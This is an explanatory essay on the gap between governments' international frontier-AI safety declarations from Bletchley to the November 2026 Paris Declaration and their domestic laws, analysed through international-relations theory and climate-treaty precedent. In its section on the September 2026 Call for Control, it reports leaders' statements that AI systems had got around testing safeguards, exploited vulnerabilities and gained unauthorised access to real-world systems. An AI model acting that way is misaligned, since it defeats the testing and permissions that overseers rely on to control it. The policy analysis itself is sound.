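# Why states' international AI safety commitments differ from the rules they make at home

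## What have states promised on AI safety?

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments from five continents, including those of the United States and China, agreed on a joint text about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Three years later the United Kingdom has no law on those systems. A government body, the AI Security Institute, tests them, but no British statute requires AI companies to give the institute access. On 9 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to others on a call of world leaders, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

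Since 2023, many other governments have also signed declarations on advanced AI and then passed weaker rules, delayed them or passed none. How far each has fallen short depends on what it promised, which takes close reading to establish.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nearly everything governments have jointly agreed about frontier models is in summit declarations, which they endorse at international meetings. These declarations are soft law, a term for international standards and declarations that are not legally binding. A minister or head of government signs a treaty, but it binds the state only after ratification, a formal step that in many countries requires a vote in parliament. None of the six main texts on frontier AI safety needed ratification, so governments could sign them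 without first finding out whether they had the votes at home to do what they promised.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They agreed that frontier models could do serious harm through misuse or loss of human control. They also agreed that governments should study the risks together and coordinate their policies, though each could take its own approach. They set no policy deadlines and appointed nobody to monitor the signatories.

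In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the summits that began at Bletchley as meant to put the science of frontier risk on a firmer footing, give companies a place to present and improve their own safety frameworks, and build cooperation on risks that cross borders. The scientific aim led to the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of experts reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what might go wrong. The panel does not examine whether governments have kept their commitments.

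A follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024 produced three separate texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration, a short statement of principle. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, this time without China, endorsed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later.

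The states' most important promise is in the Ministerial Statement. Ministers agreed to work out together the thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would count as severe if its developer did nothing to reduce it, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. No other promise by states in the six texts came as close to having a deadline. Companies promised that each would publish its own safety framework by the same summit, setting out the risks it would consider intolerable.

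France held its summit in Paris in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the closing statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The full text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals that ministers in Seoul had wanted ready by then. In its one paragraph on safety, the signatories "commend" the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Most of the rest concerns access to AI in poorer countries, energy use, jobs and a new platform for public-interest AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks took place away from the venue, in hotels around Paris that participants had booked in a hurry.

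The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions of national security. American officials reportedly disliked its multilateral tone and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Times*, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that the United States had told the organisers to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The published text does not mention existential risk but does mention the environment and the United Nations. JD Vance, the American vice president, raised a broader objection, telling delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC article *UK and US refuse to sign international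 AI declaration*.

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its New Delhi Declaration drew 89 endorsements from countries and international organisations, according to Konstantinos Komaitis's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American research group. The signatories set out principles on shared benefits, national sovereignty, energy-efficient infrastructure and wider access to AI. Komaitis found no specific commitment on enforceable safety standards and no means of enforcement. The drafters also did not mention the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations had just created to carry on this kind of work. In the summit's defence, Komaitis argues that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, and that people remember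 them for practical results such as the British institute.

The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the safety content shrank. Six texts are too few to prove a rule, but the two trends may be related. Governments give up almost nothing by endorsing principles about access and growth, but common limits on frontier models would mainly bind the few countries that have frontier developers.

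### The two texts of autumn 2026

Safety became the main focus again in September 2026, but with fewer signatories than before. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in its Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later the count was 21, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the large AI powers that had not joined.

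The leaders said they were writing because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In their open letter, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

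The word "mandatory" is odd in that first request, because the leaders addressed it to companies. A company can promise to test its models, but only a legislature or a regulator can make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised to introduce a bill. The Call has no deadline, and it mentions a monitoring body only as something governments might some day explore creating.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty heads of government, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French government calls the Paris Call. The declaration is very different from the statement issued at the Paris summit in February 2025, though the two are easy to confuse. Governments and companies both signed it, and much of it concerns testing, incidents and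 control.

Counts of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but ten companies and four civil-society groups. It carries a note that the list was still open and changing, which probably explains most of the difference. Press reports such as Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) used the figure of six governments.

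It is unclear whether Japan signed. The Dutch list, the fullest official record of the governments that signed, includes the Japanese government. But two days after the meeting, a German news site reported that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had called for closer cooperation on AI safety but had not signed (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). The British government's account of the call does not mention a signature either. The Canadian list includes the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which the Dutch list leaves out, so a clerical mix-up is possible.

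The wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies slightly between published versions. In the Dutch text and the one on the Élysée's website, the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version lacks "verification". The difference has no legal effect because the text is non-binding, but verification tends to cause the most trouble in such agreements.

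The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, though there were many fewer signatories than guests.

The group of signatories also changes each time. Five of the 20 countries that backed the September Call at its launch signed in November. Only Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on all three lists, from February 2025, September 2026 and November 2026. None of the four is home to the companies with the strongest models. The Paris Declaration has no deadline or monitoring body, only a plan for "a structured framework for cooperation" and a mention of an existing network of government testing institutes.

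### Four promises and their verbs

Four promises recur in these texts and are specific enough to compare with national law: agreed risk thresholds, outside testing of models, reporting of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. The strength of each promise depends largely on the verb used to state it.

A government that "recognises" a need has stated an opinion and doesn't have to do anything to keep its word. A government that undertakes to "explore" an idea has promised some process, perhaps a study or a few meetings, and can then drop the idea without breaking its word. A government that "commits" to an act has promised to do it, and anyone can check later whether it did. To "call for" something is to ask somebody else to do it. The Paris Declaration mixes these verbs, sometimes within a single topic. On liability, for example, policy makers only "recognize the need" for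 laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

| Promise | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed risk thresholds | UN members to "explore" an institution that would convene states when models cross thresholds | Absent |
| Outside testing | Companies asked to develop protocols with "mandatory" testing before release | Developers commit to "support" independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
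| Incident reporting | Governments asked to strengthen "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" |

States have retreated from their plan to agree on thresholds, which set in advance what a developer must do after a given test result. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model can walk an amateur through making a pathogen, a threshold would settle whether the developer must fix the model, hold it back or merely record the finding. In Seoul, ministers planned to agree on thresholds within months. By September 2026, leaders were asking for talks about a body that would act when models cross thresholds, although states had not agreed on any. In November they left thresholds out of the Paris Declaration. Its list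 of earlier achievements includes the commitments that companies made in Seoul but not the ministers' statement. If any thresholds remain in force, they are the ones each company set for itself.

The Paris Declaration has one sentence on testing, which commits signatories to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation by third parties. This promise is only as demanding as the national standards, and it requires nothing where no authority has set any. It therefore depends on domestic law, which an international promise might have been expected to bring about.

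The developers promise to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that continuing to exclude them is consistent with its existing practices. By contrast, the developers' promise to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, is limited only to operations under their control. The signatories also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. It will be easy to check whether the repository exists, but each publisher decides which findings are sensitive.

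The heading on incident reporting is stronger than the text beneath it. In the heading, policy makers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning ...". In the text, they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements to classify incidents consistently and share news of serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI. They also recognise the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could fully comply with that sentence by exploring the question and concluding that no mechanism would help. The September Call is firmer on this point, but it is a request, and the governments that signed it were partly addressing themselves.

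Whistleblower protection is the most recent of the four promises and the most strongly worded, as the only one to which governments alone "commit" in the Paris Declaration. They are to offer channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A ministry could open a confidential hotline within weeks. Removing the fear of retaliation is harder, because an engineer who reports an employer needs protection against dismissal and against lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. In most countries that requires a statute, so this part of the promise has to go through parliament, although the declaration itself did not.

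### The implementation gap

A state's implementation gap is the difference between what it promised abroad and what its domestic measures deliver. Part of it is the adoption gap, caused by rules that were never passed or are weaker than promised, and the rest is the outcome gap, caused by rules that exist but do not achieve their aims.

An adoption gap occurs if, for example, a government endorses shared reporting of serious AI incidents at a summit, but its ministry's bill requiring developers to report them dies in committee. If parliament does pass the bill and gives developers three days to report, there can still be an outcome gap. A year later, the regulator might have received two reports, have no staff to look for others, and have fined nobody, while journalists have uncovered a dozen incidents that companies did not report.

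The distinction matters because different people can close each part of the gap, and because one part is much easier to see. Anyone can look up whether a law exists and compare its wording with the declaration. Finding an outcome gap means knowing about unreported incidents, which are hard to count. For some years after it passes a law, a country can therefore appear to be keeping its promises better than it is.

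Measuring either part also requires a starting point, which depends on how each promise was worded. A government that only recognised the value of reporting and then did nothing broke no promise, even if its voters thought it had made one. The fairest starting point is probably the firmest wording each government has endorsed on each promise. Canada signed in both September and November, so on incident reporting it should be held to the stronger September text. The United Kingdom did not sign in September, so it should be held only to its recognition that reporting is valuable. The order of strictness is different for thresholds. British ministers helped to write and endorse the Seoul plan to agree on common limits, and nothing they have signed since has replaced it.

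## Why would a government sign a promise and not carry it out?

A government may fail to turn an international promise into law for many reasons. British ministers may have endorsed the Seoul plan for common risk thresholds in good faith and then failed to persuade their colleagues. They may have found the plan too vague to act on, or only wanted a day of good publicity. Ministers who failed to persuade their colleagues need allies at home, but if they never meant to keep the promise, somebody has to keep asking them about it.

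Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1980s over why governments sign promises they don't carry out, mostly by studying agreements on trade, money, pollution and human rights. Most of those agreements are legally binding, unlike the AI declarations, so applying the findings to AI requires some care.

### Bargaining at two tables

A head of government who negotiates abroad has to satisfy both foreign counterparts and the legislators, ministries, parties and lobby groups at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game, and uses the term win-set for the range of international deals that could gain enough domestic support. If the win-sets of two countries do not overlap, they cannot reach a deal that both will carry out.

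Suppose governments want a rule on testing frontier models, and its strictness can run from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the strictest anyone has proposed). Negotiators agree on 6. One of the countries has no rule yet, and its legislature will accept at most 4. If the agreement is a treaty, the legislature has to vote on it as it stands, because any change would reopen the talks. It votes no, and the country stays at 0. If the agreement is a declaration, the legislature doesn't vote on it, so the minister can sign at 6. The disagreement comes up a year or two later, over a bill to carry out the promise. The legislature cuts the bill to 4, or the ministry sees that it lacks the votes and never introduces it.

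| What happens | Strictness promised | Domestic rule | Implementation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty; negotiators misjudge the legislature | 6, never ratified | 0 | The promise never takes effect |
| Treaty; negotiators know the legislature's limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Declaration; legislature weakens the bill | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Declaration; ministry drops the bill | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A country can end up with the same domestic rule, at 4, whether it signs a modest treaty or an overambitious declaration. The gap of 2 between the declaration and the rule comes entirely from overpromising, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how strict a country's rules are.

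Putnam noted that negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never bring home a treaty that was going to fail. An upcoming vote gives them a strong reason to find out. Declarations don't need a vote, so one would expect ministers to promise more in them than in treaties. Putnam used "ratification" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs, even an informal one such as trade unions cooperating with an austerity plan. In that sense a declaration also needs ratification, but the decision comes later and gets less attention.

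Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it tries to keep its word but cannot win support at home. In the Kennedy Round trade negotiations of the 1960s, for example, American officials agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament.

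A win-set is smaller when a minority can block a deal, as in the United States, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. Putnam also expected small win-sets in large, self-sufficient countries, where most people lose little if talks collapse. When the costs of a deal fall on a few groups, those groups tend to have special influence over the decision. This closely describes rules on frontier models, because a handful of companies would bear most of the cost while the public would benefit.

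Domestic politics can also make a government keep a promise, even one with no legal force. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls by the end of 1980, and Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. They carried out almost everything, although Carter's decontrol finished only in October 1981, after the presidential election. Putnam found that in each government a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had too little support to get it alone. Schmidt posed as reluctant in public, but his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured.

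Bonn is a single case, and Putnam chose it because it had gone well. He also admitted that nobody can know for certain what the three governments would have done without the summit. But the case suggests that, for any AI declaration, it is useful to ask whether somebody inside the government already wanted the law and needed a push from abroad.

### Vague texts and weak ministries

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. They thought most shortfalls have more ordinary causes than the domestic fight Putnam's account assumes. States consent to treaties after long negotiations that take account of their interests, they reasoned, and officials then follow the rules by routine because deciding each time whether to comply would take too much effort. They acknowledged that this was an assumption,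 and thought nobody could prove statistically either that states generally keep their agreements or that they generally break them when it suits them.

They blamed most of the departures that do occur on ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time that change takes. The world trade rules' ban on import quotas is an example of ambiguity. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States, so Washington never imposed a quota. Lawyers could argue for years about whether that broke the rules, or about whether a government had kept a promise to support testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

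Capacity matters most when a government has to change what other people do. A state can keep a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes legislation, detailed regulations and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption as required, and experts concluded that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. AI rules resemble the sulphur case because companies build the frontier models, and a regulator needs staff who can examine them.

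States can strengthen a weak agreement over time. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more on ozone than to cooperate on research and policy. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by the same date. Defenders of the AI summits could hope for similar progress, but so far the states' texts on risk thresholds have become weaker. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul planned to agree on thresholds, but the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 leaves them out.

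Chayes and Chayes conceded one exception, that a state may enter an agreement to please an audience, with little intention of carrying it out. They thought this happened with human rights agreements.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was generally high and that states seldom punished one another, but rejected the inference that enforcement hardly matters. They compared it to the reasoning of a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals play as accurately as before. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

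States tend to choose treaties they can already keep, so Downs and colleagues wanted to measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that most treaties are shallow. They admitted that the measure was crude, because it requires estimating something that never happened, and suggested using the situation at signing or the trend before it as a stand-in. When OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, they promised to support outside evaluation "consistent with existing practices", a commitment whose depth is close to zero by this measure.

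To see why deep agreements are harder to keep, consider the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple model in which two players choose, round after round, whether to keep a deal or break it. Each round has four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation: what a government gets if it breaks the deal while the other keeps it.
- R, the reward: what each gets if both keep it.
- P, the punishment: what each gets if both break it.
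- S, the sucker's payoff: what a government gets if it alone keeps the deal.

The order is T > R > P > S. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. At δ = 0.9, a point next year counts for 0.9 of a point today. Suppose that any breach ends cooperation for good, so that both players get P in every later round. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A government that always keeps the deal then gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it breaks the deal, it gets T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

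δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheater's payoff will fall once the other side retaliates.

A shallow deal, such as publishing a summary of safety tests, might have T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the condition gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A deep deal, such as holding back any model that crosses a danger threshold, might have T = 9, R = 4 and P = 1, which gives (9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = 0.625. The last two columns of the table below show what a government with a discount factor of 0.6 would get from each choice.

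| Deal | Lowest δ at which the deal holds | Value of keeping it at δ = 0.6 | Value of breaking it at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Deep (T = 9, R = 4, P = 1) | 0.625 | 10 | 10.5 |

This government keeps the shallow deal and breaks the deep one, even though it would gain more from mutual compliance with the deep deal than from anything the shallow one can offer. A government that expects to lose the next election, or believes the next two years will decide who leads in AI, in effect gives less weight to future payoffs (a lower δ) and will break more deals.

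Downs and colleagues modeled a more detailed version about tariffs, in which the length of the punishment can vary. Two countries with a discount factor of 0.95 start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to keep them both to the deal. The deepest cut they can sustain, even if the punishment never ends, is 37.19 percent.

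The threat of retaliation need not be written into an agreement. According to Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, Downs and colleagues showed that expected retaliation helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union to some arms control agreements without formal enforcement provisions. But someone has to notice a breach and be willing to respond. If the other signatories keep cooperating anyway, the cheater gains in every round, and the promise isn't worth keeping however much the cheater values future gains. The AI declarations have no monitor and no penalty, so under this model governments will carry out only what they would have done anyway. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues gives the argument some support, finding that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects.

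The Bonn summit counts against the model. The package contained no safeguards against cheating, and the Germans and Japanese had irreversibly done their part more than six months before Carter acted. He could have benefited from their concessions without keeping his pledge, yet almost nobody on either side of the debate in his administration treated the pledge as irrelevant. The model treats each government as a single player, so it leaves out the advisers who wanted decontrol all along.

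### Do promises change states or sort them?

Even perfect compliance might be weak evidence that an agreement changed what governments do. Suppose five of ten countries already plan to pass a law on AI testing. Those five sign a declaration promising one and then pass their laws, while the other five do neither. Every signatory has kept its promise, but the declaration has changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect, which arises whenever the states that join an agreement already differed from those that stayed out.

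The best-known dispute about this question concerns Article VIII of the agreement that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept the article promise to use a single exchange-rate system and to leave payments for everyday foreign trade unrestricted. A transitional clause let IMF members delay accepting it, so the political scientist Beth Simmons could compare governments that had accepted the duty with others that had not. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), she concluded that governments use the commitment to signal their intentions and then comply largely to protect their reputations. They were also more likely to commit and to comply when their neighbours did.

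von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined the same article and asked whether the legal commitment was doing the work. Some of the reasons for accepting Article VIII, such as a finance minister's private belief in open markets, never appear in a dataset, and they would lead a government to lift restrictions whether or not it had signed. When Jana von Stein used a statistical model meant to allow for such hidden factors, the commitment turned out to have little power of its own. On this view the treaty mostly screens states and does little to constrain them.

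Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and change how they behave, just as a university that admits only good students may still teach them something. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how unobserved factors were distributed. When they compared treaty members with otherwise similar non-members, they again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

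Neither side could run an experiment, and the answer depended on the statistical method, so the question remains open. Simmons and Hopkins are surely right that evidence that a treaty screens its signatories does not rule out that it also constrains them. For the AI declarations, though, screening is the more natural starting assumption. Article VIII is a legal duty, and lenders and trading partners can punish a government that breaks it. A government that ignores a summit text faces no such punishment. The countries that signed repeatedly also have no leading frontier developer to regulate, unlike the United States, which stayed away each time.

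### Signing instead of acting

A promise could also make action less likely. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined data on 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better practices than those that had not, but violations were common. After Hathaway controlled for other differences between countries, ratification was often associated with a worse record than expected. She later wrote that the average torture practices of countries inside and outside the Convention against Torture were "nearly impossible to distinguish".

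One explanation is that treaties have two roles. They are meant to change what governments do, but they also let a government declare where it stands. If nobody checks whether the government keeps its promise, it gets credit for the declaration either way, and that credit can ease the pressure for real reform.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used data on government repression between 1976 and 1999 to describe a "paradox of empty promises." They argued that governments often ratified human rights treaties as window dressing, and that some behaved worse afterwards. But the growing legitimacy of human rights also gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to, and the study found that this pressure from civil society improved governments' practices.

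It is hard to know how much of the apparent worsening is real. Much of the statistical work uses scores such as the Political Terror Scale, which researchers began compiling in the early 1980s from the US State Department's human rights reports (Simmons 2023, *Mobilizing Civil Rights*). If a government lets in more monitors after it ratifies, outsiders learn about more abuses, and its score may worsen even if its conduct has not changed. Governments may also ratify because a crisis has drawn attention to them, in which case the crisis explains both the signature and the abuses. It is more certain that many governments ratified and then did not improve, which is enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of intent.

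AI summits offer good conditions for substituting promises for action. Putnam observed in 1988 that Western summits had come to stress publicity over substance, which let leaders enjoy the political benefits of a summit without having to reach a difficult agreement. But substitution works only if it satisfies the people asking for action, or at least quiets them for a while, so a government under no pressure to regulate AI gains little by pretending that it will. In a related tactic, mock compliance, a state adopts a rule on paper but avoids enforcing it, as some did with bank-capital standards, but this can start only once there is a rule.

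### Promises as a tool for domestic groups

The more optimistic reply is that even an insincere promise can constrain the government that made it. *Why Comply?* (Dai, 2005) starts from the fact that every international agreement creates winners and losers inside each country, and the winners have a reason to police their own government. In its game-theoretic model, whether a government complies depends on how many votes the competing groups can swing and how much they know about the government's actions. International bodies that cannot punish governments can therefore still matter if they give voters useful information.

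Voters' lack of information could weaken compliance with AI commitments. A developer knows in detail what a testing law would cost it, but few voters could say whether their government has kept a promise about incident reporting. Dai's later work, *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006), applies the same logic to democracies. Elections help compliance only if the groups with electoral influence gain from it. Where opponents of the agreement have more influence, elections can push a government to break its word. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, found that democracies varied considerably in how well they kept world trade agreements and traced part of the variation to their electoral systems.

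In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) combined statistics with case studies and found that ratification led to better practices on average, which contradicts Hathaway's result. She accepted that some governments ratify as a gamble, expecting little pressure to comply. Sometimes they are wrong, because a treaty can put a neglected subject on the national agenda, give people a text to rely on in court, and encourage citizens to organise by strengthening their claims.

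An international commitment probably helps a law's supporters most when they are strong but not quite strong enough to pass it alone. Very weak supporters will fail even with one, and very strong supporters don't need one. At Bonn, the factions in favour of the promised policies were in that middle position.

An AI declaration gives campaigners less leverage than a human rights treaty does, because it creates no legal duty and nobody can sue a government for breaking it. Campaigners and opposition legislators can still quote it in parliament, and firm verbs make it more useful to them. "You committed to protect whistleblowers" is a much more awkward charge for a minister than "you recognised the value of reporting".

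### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same government, and they predict the same behavior in many cases. They differ in what they predict will happen before and after a government signs.

| Explanation | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Two-level game | Ministers introduce bills, and legislatures weaken or reject them. Gaps are widest where a policy needs the consent of many veto players (legislatures, courts or coalition partners able to block it). |
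| Managerial | Gaps are widest where the text is vaguest and the ministry poorest. They shrink with time, clearer guidance and technical help. |
| Enforcement | Rich, well-staffed governments keep cheap promises and break costly ones, even when the wording is clear. Gaps shrink when a breach brings a penalty. |
| Selection | Signatories were already moving towards regulation before they signed, and their pace does not change afterwards. |
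| Signing as a substitute | Work on legislation slows after the signature, and ministers cite the declaration as a reason not to legislate. |
| Domestic constituencies | Campaigners and legislators quote the declaration. Laws follow where those groups have votes and good information, even if the government signed without enthusiasm. |

Cases in which no bill ever appears are the hardest to classify. The ministry may have counted the votes and given up, as in the two-level game, or it may never have intended to write a bill. The size of the government's majority is some evidence, since a prime minister who controls the legislature cannot easily blame it. Drafts, consultation papers and budgets are better evidence, because officials who meant to legislate usually leave some trace of trying, such as a consultation that closed without a reply or a team hired and later disbanded.

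When a policy stalled also matters, because the leader who signed the promise may have left office by then. The United States sponsored the negotiations on the Law of the Sea Convention, which lasted more than ten years, but a new administration then found the result unacceptable. If work on a law stops within weeks of an election, the new government most likely never wanted the promise its predecessor made.

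## What happened after the climate agreements?

Governments have made international promises about greenhouse gases since 1992, under two different systems. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries legally binding targets and a penalty for missing them. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Because emissions can be counted, researchers have measured how far governments fell short, which nobody can yet do for AI safety.

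### Binding targets, then chosen ones

Under the Kyoto Protocol, negotiators set a ceiling on each industrialised country's emissions for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5 percent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no ceilings. A government likely to exceed its ceiling could buy spare allowances from another country or earn credits by paying for cleaner projects abroad. Each industrialised country filed a yearly inventory of its emissions, which teams of experts checked.

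Suppose a country could emit 500 million tonnes over the five years and emitted 550 million. It could buy allowances for the extra 50 million tonnes. If it didn't, it would lose 65 million tonnes of its next allowance, 1.3 for every tonne of excess, and could no longer sell allowances. But the country would negotiate its own next ceiling, so it could ask for 65 million tonnes more or refuse to accept a second ceiling. It could also leave the protocol on a year's notice.

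All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period ended it in compliance, nine of them only by using the trading system. This illustrates the problem Downs and colleagues described, that perfect compliance may only mean the promises were easy. Russia and its neighbours were well below their emissions ceilings because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s. The United States and Canada, which faced some of the hardest cuts, were no longer in the system when the period ended.

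Negotiators in Paris gave up on shared ceilings and penalties and built a system known as pledge and review, which runs in a five-year cycle:

1. Each government writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and sends it to the United Nations.
2. It must pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting the target.
3. Every two years it reports its emissions and progress, and technical experts review the report.
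4. Every five years, starting in 2023, all the governments together take stock of their collective progress, without grading any one country.
5. Each then submits a new target, which is supposed to go further than the last.

The Paris Agreement legally requires a government to submit an emissions target and report on it, but not to meet it. The Obama administration needed this arrangement because binding targets would probably have required a Senate vote, which it would have lost. In the last hours of the conference, after the Americans objected, the organisers changed "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets. The designers hoped that publicity and the example of other countries would push each round of targets higher.

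Some countries have fallen behind even on submitting their targets. By October 2026 only about two thirds had submitted the new round, according to a summary of the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest annual review, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

### How large is the gap?

The total shortfall on climate is the implementation gap plus the ambition gap, which is the difference between the emissions cuts states have promised and the cuts the temperature goal requires.

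A group of modelling teams made an early estimate of both in 2020. They picked about ten high-impact policies in each G20 economy, leaving out any adopted after 2017, and ran them through nine computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. They then compared the emissions projected for 2030 with those in a world without new climate policies since 2010, and in one where governments kept their Paris pledges. They measured emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

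| Scenario | Median projection of global emissions in 2030, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| No new climate policies after 2010 | 63.9 |
| Policies in force | 59.3 |
| Pledges fully met | 51.9 |

Existing policies left emissions 22.4 billion tonnes above the cheapest path to keeping warming below 2°C and 28.2 billion tonnes above the path to 1.5°C. Keeping every pledge, including those that depended on foreign aid, would have closed about a third of the gap to 2°C, and the pledges were too small to close the rest.

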